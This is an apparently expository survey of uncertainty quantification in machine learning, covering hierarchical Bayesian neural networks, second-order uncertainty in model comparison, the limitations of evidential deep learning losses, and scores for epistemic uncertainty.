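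With 200 well-determined weights, the error in τ² falls to about 10%. MacKay (1999), in *Comparison of Approximate Methods for Handling Hyperparameters*, concludes that fitting then causes negligible error in predictions. This conclusion applies when many weights share one scale, but not when each weight has its own, because γ is then at most 1 for each scale.

David Wolpert objected to the framework in *On the Use of Evidence in Neural Networks*. He argued that fitting τ only introduces error, because the integral over τ can be done exactly, which gives a fixed prior on the weights. MacKay's reply objected to the next step, in which Wolpert and others maximised the resulting posterior to find the single most probable set of weights. In many dimensions, the highest point of a distribution can be far from most of its probability. For example, a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions is densest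 at the origin, but 90% of its probability lies in a thin shell with a radius of about 31.6.

Suppose the example also includes four unmeasured parts. They add no information, so the estimates for the measured parts should stay the same, and in the evidence framework they do. If the program instead integrates over τ and then takes the most probable values, the estimate for the part measured at 3.2 falls from 2.8 to 0.04, with an error bar of only ±0.11. Integrating over τ is therefore an improvement only if the program also averages over the weights.

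*Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (Neal, 1992) updates the weights by simulating the motion of a particle on a surface defined by the posterior. This technique, now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, explores the weights faster than a random walk. In the later form of the method, the sampler alternates these moves with draws of the prior scale τ given the current weights. With k weights and an inverse-gamma(a, b) hyperprior on τ², the new τ² comes from an inverse-gamma(a + k/2, b + Σw²/2) distribution. The network's prediction is the average over all the sampled pairs of weights and scales.

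Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, reports good results with large networks on small datasets, which suggests that the amount of data need not limit the size of a Bayesian neural network. It also reports that the method can detect which inputs are relevant by giving each input its own scale, which shrinks towards zero if the input is irrelevant.

### What each approximation keeps

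Modern approximations differ in how they handle the scale, and the name of a method does not always settle it.

| Method | Treatment of the weights | Uncertainty in the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace approximation | A Gaussian around the most probable weights | Usually none, because predictions use one fitted or fixed value |
| Variational inference | A simple distribution made as close as possible to the posterior | Present only if that distribution also covers the scale |
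| Markov chain sampling | Many draws from the posterior | Present if the sampler also draws the scale |
| Ensemble | Several networks trained from different starting points | At most an informal spread of fitted values |

*Empowering Bayes with sources of uncertainty* (2026) gives an example of variational inference over both levels, the weights and the scales. It uses a *horseshoe* prior, which shrinks most weights strongly towards zero but lets a few stay large. The approximate posterior treats all the weights and scales as independent, so it loses the link between a large weight and a large scale.

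Bayesian neural networks trained by sampling can also lack a full hierarchy. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares Bayesian neural networks, some of them trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Its model places a prior on the noise scale but fixes the prior scales of the weights according to the network's size. The results therefore include uncertainty about the noise level but not about the width of the weight prior.

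The computation that full sampling requires is the main reason to accept less. Amirkhanian and Huber (2025), in *From Overfitting to Reliability*, call Markov chain methods the gold standard but note how computationally demanding they are.

### Recent hierarchical networks

Amirkhanian and Huber designed a hierarchical network that works without sampling or gradients. They place a hyperprior on the mean and covariance of each layer's weights, so the weights follow a multivariate Student t distribution. The network processes training examples one at a time and updates this distribution with closed-form formulas. These formulas rely on several approximations, including the assumption that weights and activations jointly follow a Student t distribution.

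The degrees of freedom of the Student t reflect the remaining uncertainty about the scale. They start at 12 and rise by 1 with each example. While they are low, a surprising output widens the distribution of the weights. After a few hundred examples, the Student t is practically Gaussian and the updates match those of earlier methods that assumed Gaussian weights, so the hierarchy matters mostly early in training.

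Amirkhanian and Huber compared eight methods on six standard regression datasets, using networks with a single hidden layer of 50 units and inputs in their original units. Their method had an average prediction error of 7.23, against 5.80 for the best method (TAGI, which assumes Gaussian weights) and 7.26 for a Laplace approximation. They also shifted or rescaled the test inputs and measured the change in negative log-likelihood, which penalises both errors and misplaced confidence. Their method's average change was 33%, the smallest of the eight.

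This stability is weaker evidence than it seems, because predictions that are too vague also change little when the inputs shift. The method's negative log-likelihood on ordinary test data was between 2.87 and 2.89 on three very different datasets, although its typical errors were 0.12, 0.49 and 0.93. The most likely explanation is that its predictive standard deviation was about 7 on all three, even though one of them consists of wine ratings on a ten-point scale. On Kin8nm, a dataset about a robot arm, the method's error of 0.49 was also about four times that of the best method.

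Habscheid and Glaubitz apply hierarchical priors to deeper networks, with four hidden layers of 64 units, to reconstruct signals with sudden jumps from noisy data. A unit can produce a sharp jump only if its weight is large, and a Gaussian prior makes large weights very improbable. A heavy-tailed prior allows large weights, but it pushes the jumps towards the middle of the signal if each unit's bias has a separate scale. A jump occurs at −b/w, where b is the bias and w is the weight, and this ratio is close to zero when only w is very large. Habscheid and Glaubitz therefore give each unit's weights and bias a shared variance, which cancels in the ratio and lets jumps occur anywhere.

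They alternate between updating the weights and setting each of these variances to its most probable value, rather than integrating over the variances, and they estimate uncertainty from an ensemble of 50 networks. They tested the method on 50 noisy observations of a signal made of flat segments, using a score that combines accuracy and spread, with lower values being better. The hierarchical ensemble scored 0.038, against 0.048 for the best ensemble with a Cauchy prior and 0.061 for the best with a Gaussian prior. The hierarchical ensemble's intervals were too wide and the Cauchy ensemble's too narrow, but the gap between nominal and actual coverage was smaller for the hierarchical ensemble, typically about 20 percentage points compared with 37.

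These results depend heavily on the network's starting weights. The hierarchical ensemble scored 0.038 when these were drawn from the prior, but 0.084 with the software's defaults, which was worse than both rivals. The exact posterior does not depend on the starting weights, so the spread of the ensemble partly reflects the optimiser. Habscheid and Glaubitz acknowledge this and plan to replace the ensembles with sampling or variational inference.

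### Uncertainty about which model is right

MacKay's scheme has one more level, which uses Bayes' rule to compare whole models. A model's *posterior probability* is proportional to its prior probability times its evidence, the probability of the data averaged over the model's parameters. These posterior probabilities are often overconfident. If every candidate model is wrong, the probability of the least wrong one tends to approach 1 as data accumulate. A small change in the data can also move most of the probability from one model to another.

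*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, points out that statisticians are usually content with full Bayesian averaging over continuous parameters but not over discrete models, even though each problem can be rewritten as the other. According to the post, there is still no "meta-Bayes" that unites the two cases.

Schmitt and colleagues do not replace the posterior model probabilities but estimate how much they would vary from one dataset to the next. Their procedure has four steps:

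1. Choose a candidate model at random, draw its parameters from its prior, and simulate a dataset as large as the real one. Compute the posterior probabilities of all candidates on this dataset, and repeat many times.
2. Group the results by the model that generated the data. Each group shows which probabilities to expect if that model is true.
3. Fit a *meta-model*, such as a Dirichlet distribution, to each group.
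4. Compute the posterior model probabilities on the real data, and use them as weights to mix the meta-models' predictions.

The mixture is a second-order distribution that predicts the model probabilities in a replication study. Schmitt and colleagues distinguish three levels of uncertainty in it: the real data may not clearly favor one model, the probabilities vary between datasets from the same model, and the meta-models are estimated from a finite number of simulations. More simulations reduce only the uncertainty about the meta-models.

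### A forecast that can mislead

Their simplest example compares two models of a rare event using 50 observations. The looser model gives the event's chance a Beta(1,10) prior, with mean 9%, and the stricter model gives it a Beta(1,20) prior, with mean 5%. With equal prior probabilities, the looser model's posterior probability is 0.37 if the event never occurs and 0.57 if it occurs five times. If it occurs 35 times, the posterior probability is 0.999, although such a result is very implausible under both models. The mixture forecasts that this probability would average only about 0.55 in a replication. Schmitt and colleagues present this as a correction for overconfidence.

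The forecast of 0.55 is doubtful because it assumes that a replication would resemble typical data from the looser model, with four or five events. If the event has really become common, a replication would again contain about 35 events and give the looser model a probability near 0.999. The simulations are more useful as a warning about both models. Fewer than one in 10,000 datasets from the looser model would give it a probability as high as 0.999, which suggests that the real data came from neither model.

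BayesBag, a method by Jonathan Huggins and Jeffrey Miller, averages the posterior over random resamples of the real data. In this example it would leave the probability close to 0.999, because most resamples would also contain about 35 events. BayesBag shows how much a model comparison would vary across datasets produced by the same process, but here it would not reveal that both models are wrong.

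Schmitt and colleagues prove that their mixture settles on the true model as data accumulate, provided the true model is among the candidates. They also tested the procedure on three more realistic problems:

| Problem | Posterior probabilities on observed data | Forecast for a replication |
|---|---|---|
| Three regression models, 10 observations | 0.05, 0.91, 0.03 | Probably much weaker support for the favourite |
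| Three models of a school influenza outbreak | 0.92, below 0.0001, 0.08 | Equally strong support for the favourite |
| Three models of a neuron's activity | 0.25, 0.30, 0.45 | Either strong support for the first model, or little for it and an even split between the others |

The regression and influenza problems have almost the same leading probability, 0.91 and 0.92, but very different forecasts, which the posterior probabilities alone cannot show. A later review, *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025), presents the framework as a way to judge whether a model comparison would replicate. But Schmitt and colleagues did not compare any of the forecasts with an actual replication.

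Posterior probabilities can also be too cautious. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* (FitzGerald, Hämmerer and colleagues, 2019) studies experiments in which each participant may follow a different model. The standard method estimates how common each model is, starting from a flat Dirichlet prior. With ten candidate models and 20 participants who all clearly follow the same one, the estimated share of that model is only (20 + 1)/(20 + 10), or 70%. The paper therefore also compares sets of candidates, which can remove poor models altogether.

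### Speeding up the comparison with neural networks

The simulations take a lot of computation because each simulated dataset requires computing the evidence for every candidate model. Three models and 200 datasets require 600 difficult integrals. Some scientific models are simulators with no usable formula for the probability of the data, which rules out the standard methods.

*Amortized Bayesian Model Comparison With Evidential Deep Learning* (Radev, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2021) replaces the integrals with neural networks trained on simulated data. One network compresses a dataset into a few summary numbers, and another uses them to estimate the probability that each model produced the data. Almost all of the computation happens before the analysis. In the neuron problem, Schmitt and colleagues trained the networks for five hours on an ordinary processor, and each dataset then took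 a fraction of a second to analyze. Elsemüller and colleagues extended the approach to hierarchical models with an architecture that ignores the order of the groups and of the observations within them.

The networks are fast, but they only approximate the posterior probabilities, which introduces a new source of error. In the neuron problem, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the model probabilities, but Schmitt and colleagues used only its mean, so their forecast leaves out the network's uncertainty about those probabilities.

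## Networks that output a distribution over probabilities

Bayesian neural networks and ensembles need many sets of weights to produce a second-order distribution. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output the parameters of this distribution, so one pass gives both a prediction and an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The method is fast and often good at flagging unfamiliar inputs. But the size of the estimated uncertainty depends on a setting in the loss and hardly at all on the amount of training data, because each training input has only one label, and no loss computed from such labels can identify the correct second-order distribution.

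### From evidence to a Dirichlet distribution

Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir gave the approach its name in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018). For each class k, their network outputs a non-negative number e_k, the *evidence* for that class. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, write the conversion into Dirichlet parameters as

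α_k = e_k + W · a_k,

where a_k is the prior probability of class k and W is the strength of the prior. Sensoy and colleagues give every class the same prior probability and set W to the number of classes, so α_k = e_k + 1. Without any evidence, the output is then the flat Dirichlet.

Suppose the network in the X-ray example outputs evidence of 8 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast". The parameters are 9 and 1, and their sum S is 10. The predicted probability of "cast" is 9/10, and the uncertainty score, W/S, is 2/10, or 0.2. Evidence of 89 and 9 would give the same prediction with an uncertainty score of 0.02.

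### Fit and penalty

The training data contain labels but no second-order distributions, so the loss has to compare an output distribution Q with a single label y. Most methods for classification use a loss of the form

L(Q, y) = E_{θ∼Q}[ℓ(θ, y)] + λ · KL(Q ‖ Dir(α₀)).

Here θ is a vector of class probabilities, ℓ is an ordinary loss such as squared error or logarithmic loss, and Dir(α₀) is usually the flat Dirichlet. KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are equal. The first term measures fit to the label, and the second is a regulariser that penalises sharp outputs. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

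The regulariser is necessary because the fit term alone always favours more evidence. With squared error, the fit term equals the squared error of the mean prediction plus the variances of the class probabilities. For the parameters (9, 1), it is 0.036 if the label is "cast" and 1.636 if the label is "no cast". For (90, 10), which has the same mean but smaller variances, it is 0.022 and 1.622, so the loss is lower whichever label appears. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that for any convex ℓ, the fit term is lowest when Q puts all its weight on a single θ. For example, if seven of ten coin tosses are heads, the output that minimises the fit term is complete certainty that the chance of heads is 0.7.

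### The main methods

| Method | Loss on the training data | Treatment of unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prior Networks (2018, 2019) | KL divergence between the output and a sharp Dirichlet centred near the label | Extra training examples with the flat Dirichlet as their target |
| Sensoy and colleagues (2018) | Average squared error plus a KL penalty | None |
| Belief Matching (2020) | Average logarithmic loss plus a KL penalty | None |
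| Posterior Networks (2020) | Average logarithmic loss minus a multiple of the output's entropy | Little evidence where training data are sparse |
| Deep evidential regression (2020) | Negative log-likelihood of a Student t distribution plus a penalty on evidence | None |

Malinin and Gales's Prior Networks need a second training set of unfamiliar inputs. For a familiar input with label y, the target is the Dirichlet distribution Dir(α₀ + ν·e_y), where e_y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and ν is a constant, typically between 100 and 1,000. The 2018 loss is the divergence from the target to the output. If doctors give a scan two different labels, the targets peak at two corners of the probability simplex, and a single Dirichlet can cover both only by spreading out, which can reduce accuracy. The 2019 version avoids this problem by reversing the divergence.

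Bertrand Charpentier, Daniel Zügner and Stephan Günnemann designed Posterior Networks to be trained without examples of unfamiliar inputs. A network that outputs α directly can produce any value for inputs far from the training data. A Posterior Network instead computes the evidence for a class as the number of training examples in that class times the estimated density of the input's features within that class. Far from the training data, the density is close to zero, so the output is close to the flat Dirichlet.

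### Outputs for regression

Alexander Amini and colleagues extended the approach to numerical outcomes in *Deep Evidential Regression* (2020). They assume that the outcome y is Gaussian with an unknown mean μ and an unknown variance σ². The network outputs the four parameters of a *normal-inverse-gamma* distribution over both, here written γ, κ, α and β:

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α, β) and μ ~ Gaussian(γ, σ²/κ).

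The aleatoric uncertainty is the average of σ², which is β/(α − 1). The epistemic uncertainty is the variance of μ, which Jürgens and colleagues give as β/((α − 1)κ). Averaging over μ and σ² gives y a Student t distribution with 2α degrees of freedom, much as averaging over an uncertain variance did in the hierarchical model. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of y under this distribution plus λ·|y − γ|·(2κ + α). The added term discourages large evidence where the prediction is wrong.

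This loss averages the predictions and then scores the average, whereas the classification losses average the scores. Jürgens and colleagues call the first approach "inner" loss minimisation and the second "outer". They prove that inner minimisation has no unique solution for either Dirichlet or normal-inverse-gamma outputs, because different second-order distributions can give the same prediction for y.

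The normal-inverse-gamma distribution has four parameters, but the Student t has only three, which are its location, scale and degrees of freedom. Suppose γ = 3 and α = 3. With κ = 4 and β = 4, the aleatoric variance is 2 and the epistemic variance is 0.5. With κ = 1/4 and β = 1, the two are swapped. Both settings give the same Student t distribution, with a variance of 2.5, so no outcome can favour one over the other. The penalty is smaller for the second setting, so training favours it. Minimising the penalty as far as possible shrinks κ towards zero and labels nearly all the variance as epistemic.

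Nis Meinert and colleagues had already found that this loss has a degenerate optimum. They attributed the method's practical success to training that stops before reaching it. Engineers still use the method. *ELECTRIC* (2026) applies it to CT reconstruction, where the epistemic part controls how strongly the reconstruction relies on a prior. The paper presents the outputs as potentially useful heuristics, not exact Bayesian uncertainties. This caution is justified because the likelihood does not determine how uncertainty is divided between the epistemic and aleatoric parts.

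### The target that most classification losses share

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that most of the classification losses are equivalent or closely related, and they worked out the ideal output. Let η(x) be the vector of true class probabilities for an input x. With logarithmic loss, the average loss over the labels of x is

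E_{θ∼Q}[−Σ_k η_k(x) log θ_k] + λ · KL(Q ‖ Dir(α₀)).

Let ν = 1/λ. Multiplying by ν and writing out the divergence gives

E_{θ∼Q}[log Q(θ) − Σ_k (α₀_k + ν·η_k(x) − 1) log θ_k] + constant.

The sum is the logarithm of a Dirichlet density with parameters α₀_k + ν·η_k(x), apart from a constant. The whole expression is therefore KL(Q ‖ Dir(α₀ + ν·η(x))) plus a constant, and it is lowest only when

Q = Dir(α₀ + ν·η(x)).

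This formula does not include the number of training examples. For two classes with α₀ = (1, 1), ν = 100 and η(x) = (0.7, 0.3), the ideal output is Dir(71, 31), which has a standard deviation of 0.045. Someone who started from Beta(1,1) and saw 70 answers of "cast" and 30 of "no cast" for the same scan would reach the same distribution. After 10,000 answers in the same proportion, the standard deviation of that person's distribution would be 0.0046, but the network's ideal output would still be Dir(71, 31).

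Changing λ changes the reported uncertainty even though η(x) stays at (0.7, 0.3):

| λ | Ideal output | Mean | Standard deviation | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dir(1.7, 1.3) | 0.567 | 0.248 | 0.184 |
| 0.1 | Dir(8, 4) | 0.667 | 0.131 | 0.205 |
| 0.01 | Dir(71, 31) | 0.696 | 0.045 | 0.209 |
| 0.0001 | Dir(7001, 3001) | 0.700 | 0.0046 | 0.210 |

The true aleatoric variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. A small λ therefore brings the mean and the aleatoric part close to their true values, but it also makes the epistemic part small whether or not the network has learned much.

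The ideal output also does not distinguish the two batches of X-ray scans. If the network cannot tell the scans in a batch apart, it can only learn their average label frequency, which is 1/2 in both batches. With ν = 100, the ideal output for both is Dir(51, 51), which has an epistemic variance of 0.002. The correct variances are 0 for the ambiguous batch and 0.25 for the mixed one.

Belief Matching and the 2019 Prior Networks share this target on familiar inputs. Posterior Networks do too, because subtracting the entropy is equivalent to penalising divergence from a flat Dirichlet. Shen and colleagues also fit the squared-error loss into their scheme, with a target that is still fixed but is not a Dirichlet. Shen and colleagues apply the penalty to every example with a constant weight. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes Sensoy and colleagues' penalty as one that reduces the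 evidence on misclassified examples and grows over the first half of training, so the theorem covers a simplified version of that method. The scheme does not cover deep evidential regression.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a sufficiently flexible network and perfect optimisation. It also applies only to inputs that occur in the training distribution. Unless training includes unfamiliar examples, the loss sets no target for other inputs, and the output there depends on how the network extrapolates.

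### Why single labels cannot reveal a second-order belief

A *strictly proper scoring rule* is a loss whose expected value is lowest only when forecasters report their true beliefs. Squared error and logarithmic loss both qualify for ordinary probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether a second-order version exists.

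Suppose a forecaster holds the second-order belief Q, reports R, and then incurs a loss L(R, y) when the label y appears. By the forecaster's own belief, the expected loss is

S(R, Q) = E_{θ∼Q}[Σ_y θ_y L(R, y)] = Σ_y m_y L(R, y),

where m_y is the mean of θ_y under Q. The belief enters this formula only through its mean.

Two different beliefs, Q₁ and Q₂, can have the same mean, as Beta(1,1) and Beta(100,100) do. Every report R then has the same expected loss under both, so S(R, Q₁) = S(R, Q₂). If the loss were strictly proper, each belief would be the uniquely best report for someone who holds it, so S(Q₁, Q₁) < S(Q₂, Q₁) and S(Q₂, Q₂) < S(Q₁, Q₂). By the equality above, the second inequality becomes S(Q₂, Q₁) < S(Q₁, Q₁), which contradicts the first, so no strictly proper loss of this kind exists.

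The proof does not require L to be continuous or convex, and L may include any regulariser. It also works for regression, with the average predictive distribution in place of the mean, and it holds under both interpretations of a second-order distribution. If Q describes how θ varies among inputs that a network cannot distinguish, single labels still give information only about the average of θ. Shen and colleagues' target is a special case. The loss depends on the labels only through η(x), so its minimiser must be a fixed function of η(x), and the regulariser determines which function.

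This impossibility result is simpler than Theorem 5.1 of Bengs and colleagues, which also rules out certain rules that are merely *proper*, meaning that the true belief has the lowest expected loss but may tie with other reports. The theorem's first condition is that the loss is almost continuous and is lower exactly when the report's mean gives the observed label a higher probability. The Brier score of the mean prediction (its squared error) is a counterexample with two classes. It meets the condition, and it is proper because any report with the correct mean attains the lowest expected loss. The logarithmic loss of the mean is a counterexample for any number of classes.

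The error is in the proof's choice of example. The proof compares Q with complete certainty in class 0 and requires m, the mean probability that Q gives to class 1, to be smaller than a bound that depends on Q. For the Brier score, this bound is m/2, and no positive m is smaller than m/2. Bengs and colleagues state the theorem in the same words in their January 2023 preprint, so the problem was not introduced at publication.

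The mistake has little effect on their main conclusion. The Brier score of the mean is proper only because it depends on nothing but the mean, so Beta(1,1), Beta(100,100) and complete certainty that θ = 1/2 all receive the same score, and training with it does not favor any of them over the others. Bengs and colleagues concluded that there "seems to be" no strictly proper loss and that their results did not completely exclude one, but the argument from the mean does exclude one among losses that use one label at a time.

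They attribute the difficulty to a missing level of observation, since the loss compares a distribution over probabilities with an outcome rather than with a probability. A sample of observed probabilities would supply that level, but they argue that no such sample can exist because each input has only one true θ. They conclude that learning at the second level has to be Bayesian. That conclusion is too strong on the frequency reading, where θ varies across inputs for which the network gives the same output. Pairs of labels for the same input provide information about this variation, because the probability that two labels agree depends on the variance of θ.

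### What the coin-toss simulations show

In 2022, Bengs and colleagues set two conditions for an acceptable loss. The expected uncertainty of its minimiser should fall as data accumulate, and the minimiser should eventually put all its weight on the true θ. They gave proofs that a regularised loss violates the second condition if λ is too large and the first if λ is too small. Shen and colleagues found that both proofs wrongly take the entropy of a point mass to be 0 instead of minus infinity. After correction, the claim about small λ no longer holds, while the claim about large λ extends to any λ above zero because a penalty on every example prevents convergence.

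Even a learner who knows θ may do best to output a spread-out distribution. For a coin known to be fair, with logarithmic loss and λ = 1, the ideal output is Beta(1.5, 1.5), which is nearly flat. Bengs and colleagues interpret such an output as "knowing the prediction does not matter". Concentrating the distribution on 1/2 would barely improve the fit and would increase the penalty.

They also simulated between 10 and 100,000 tosses of a fair coin and of a coin with a 5% chance of heads, using squared error. The entropy of the best second-order distribution could range from 0 (complete certainty) to 9.97 bits (a flat distribution). With λ = 0.00001, the entropy was 0 after only 10 tosses. With λ = 10, it was still 4.87 bits after 100,000 tosses of the fair coin, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.007, more than four times the standard error of the observed frequency.

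In these simulations, the entropy falls as tosses accumulate whenever λ is large enough to have an effect. The figures closely fit a standard deviation of √(λ/2n) after n tosses, which is what a single penalty for the whole dataset would produce. Neural network training usually applies the penalty once per example, so the total penalty grows with the data and its influence doesn't fade. Bengs and colleagues identify this as the difference from ordinary Bayesian learning, which uses one prior for the whole dataset.

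Even with a single penalty, λ must still be chosen. By the same formula, λ = 0.5 would give the correct standard error for the fair coin, but the biased coin would need about 0.1. With logarithmic loss and λ = 1, a single penalty would give exactly the Bayesian posterior for either coin. This works because all the tosses share one θ. In a neural network, each input has its own θ, so a Bayesian treatment has to put the prior on the weights.

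### Comparing networks with retrained copies

Jürgens and colleagues tested whether trained networks come close to a reasonable standard, which they call the *reference distribution*. This is the distribution of first-order predictions that would result from retraining an ordinary network on many fresh datasets of the same size. It depends on the architecture and training method, and they do not present it as the one true epistemic uncertainty, but it has a definite scale, which shrinks as the datasets grow.

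They drew inputs x between 0 and 0.5, with labels that were 1 with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). For each training set size (100, 500 and 1,000 examples), they trained an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh datasets and compared the resulting predictions with the Beta distributions from evidential networks of the same design.

Without a regulariser, the networks trained with the outer loss produced extremely narrow distributions. Adding one with λ = 0.01 widened them, but they still differed substantially from the reference, especially for inputs above 0.5, where there were no training data. Other values of λ up to 0.5 did not noticeably reduce their distance from the reference.

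In a second experiment, Jürgens and colleagues trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples from different random starting weights. With the unregularised outer loss, the Beta parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. With the inner loss, the parameters differed widely between runs, as expected from the proof of non-uniqueness. Regularisation made the parameters more stable with both losses. Jürgens and colleagues describe regularisation as setting an "uncertainty budget", because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples and the network can only distribute it among them. If the budget is too small, the network cannot match the reference anywhere near the data.

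### Ablations on image classifiers

Shen and colleagues tested the methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they added training examples, test accuracy rose but the average epistemic uncertainty on test images stayed almost constant, as their theorem predicts. The aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, even though the images and labels were the same.

They also measured how well the methods separated CIFAR-10 images from four other kinds of image, including house numbers and clothing. They tried four values of λ, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and smaller values generally gave better separation. This suggests that large differences in total evidence matter more for this task than a realistic amount of uncertainty.

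Another test on artificial two-dimensional data replaced the usual loss with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target, which barely changed the maps of uncertainty. Adding density estimates or unfamiliar training examples made more difference to the maps, and Belief Matching, which uses neither, could not separate familiar regions from unfamiliar ones. On real images, neither addition clearly helped. Methods that use unfamiliar training examples were sensitive to the architecture, and the density models worked poorly even with a moderate number of features.

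Shen and colleagues conclude that these methods are better understood as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. An earlier detection method, based on an *energy* score, trains an ordinary classifier so that the sum of its exponentiated logits is large for familiar inputs and small for unfamiliar ones. In an evidential network, the sum of the Dirichlet parameters is trained to follow the same pattern. A method can therefore perform well in detection tests even though its epistemic variance has no statistical meaning.

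### Learning from an ensemble instead of labels

The remedy that Shen and colleagues propose is to let the second-order distribution come from variation between models. Their *Bootstrap Distillation* has two stages:

1. Train 100 ordinary classifiers, each on a random 80% of the training data.
2. Train one network to output a Dirichlet distribution that gives high probability to the 100 predictions for each input.

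The proof about single labels does not apply to the second stage, because the network learns from probability vectors and so can learn how much they vary. Earlier methods use the same second stage with predictions from an ordinary ensemble or from dropout, which switches off some of a network's units at random.

Bootstrap Distillation was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images and identifying its own errors on CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its advantage over the older evidential methods was clearest on CIFAR-100. Its epistemic uncertainty also fell as the training set grew. The method requires training 100 additional classifiers, but the final network is as fast as any other evidential network.

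The scale of the result still needs checking, because two random subsets that each contain 80% of the data overlap heavily, and models trained on them differ less than models trained on fresh datasets. For a simple observed frequency, the standard deviation across such subsets is only half the actual standard error. The correction is harder to work out for a neural network, which also varies with its random starting weights. Shen and colleagues leave the theory of the method to future work.

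### Defences and repairs since 2025

Most recent work keeps the single network and aims either to justify the loss better or to improve its behaviour in training. Liu and colleagues defend evidential deep learning as a form of generalised Bayesian inference. In their account, the network's evidence acts as pseudo-counts that depend on the input, and the usual loss approximates a Bayesian update in which each label has an adjustable weight. They also show that with K classes, when the sum S of the Dirichlet parameters is large, the mutual information is approximately (K − 1)/(2S) nats. The score W/S is therefore a sensible summary of how spread out the Dirichlet is. But the update starts from a fresh prior for every input and uses one label, so S does not count the relevant training data. Liu and colleagues accept that the epistemic uncertainty does not reach zero even with infinite data.

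*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives its loss from a similar argument and proves a generalisation bound that is tightest when α = e + 1. It also adds a layer that keeps the evidence for all classes from growing too large. Belief Matching also has a variational derivation, but its target is still fixed, so such a derivation does not solve the problem of scale by itself.

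Other fixes address problems in training. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that gradients vanish where a network outputs no evidence, so the network cannot learn from the examples it is most uncertain about. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025) introduces F-EDL, which replaces the Dirichlet with a more flexible family of distributions.

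Ni and colleagues make the largest change by replacing probability theory with possibility theory. Their method, DAPPr, defines the plausibility of a prediction for an input as the plausibility of the best-fitting weights that produce it. Computing this exactly is infeasible, so they assume that a large network can change its prediction for one training example without affecting its fit to the others. The plausibility of a prediction then depends only on the probability it gives to the example's label. A prediction of 0.3 for that label has a plausibility of 0.3, whether the training set has a thousand examples or a million. DAPPr has a clear derivation, but its simplified target, like the older ones, does not depend on the sample size.

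Ni and colleagues compared how well the methods detect unfamiliar images. In the table, 100 is a perfect score, and "EDL" is the method of Sensoy and colleagues. The EDL and F-EDL scores come from the F-EDL paper.

| Method | CIFAR-10 against house numbers | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 against house numbers | CIFAR-100 against TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 79.1 | 84.2 | 56.2 | 70.1 |
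| Posterior Networks | 82.3 | 82.3 | 54.9 | 61.7 |
| F-EDL | 91.2 | 88.4 | 75.4 | 80.6 |
| DAPPr | 91.7 | 89.4 | 73.3 | 79.1 |
| Ordinary ensemble | 86.9 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 80.0 |
| Ensemble of DAPPr networks | 94.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 | 80.9 |

The newer single networks perform much better than the original method and roughly match an ordinary ensemble with a fraction of the computation. But these scores depend only on how the inputs rank, so they cannot show whether the newer networks have fixed the scale of the uncertainty. For example, multiplying every Dirichlet parameter by ten would reduce each reported standard deviation by roughly two thirds but leave all the scores unchanged.

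Some papers that apply these networks now accept this limit. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses an evidential network to estimate, from clicks on search results, how relevant each result is and how much its position affected the clicks. The paper acknowledges that nothing in the loss pushes the distribution towards the right shape, and it relies on an entropy regulariser and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. The distribution can still help to rank estimates by reliability, but its width depends partly on when training stopped.

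## Scoring the uncertainty in a second-order distribution

A program that selects scans to send to an expert, or images to label next, has to reduce each second-order distribution to a single number. Researchers have proposed many scores for this, and two scores can rank the same pair of distributions in opposite orders. Specifying the decision the score will be used for resolves much of this disagreement.

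Two beliefs about a coin's chance of heads, θ, show where the scores differ. Under the *flat belief*, θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Under the *split belief*, θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the coin always lands the same way but the learner doesn't know which. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) used this pair to criticise the standard entropy scores in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Both beliefs have mean 1/2 and a total entropy of 1 bit. Someone with the flat belief seems to know nothing about the coin, while someone with the split belief has excluded every value of θ except two. Yet mutual information and variance both assign far more epistemic uncertainty to the split belief.

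### The main scores

In the table, m is the mean of θ, H is entropy, and θ′ is a second, independent draw from the same belief. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two coins' outcome distributions.

| Score | Epistemic uncertainty for two outcomes | Flat belief | Split belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | H(m) − E[H(θ)] | 0.28 | 1 |
| Variance | E[(θ − m)²] | 0.083 | 0.25 |
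| Distance to a reference set | smallest E\|θ − q\| over all q | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Zero-one loss | E[max(θ, 1 − θ)] − max(m, 1 − m) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Expected pairwise divergence (bits) | E[KL(θ ‖ θ′)] | 0.72 | infinite |

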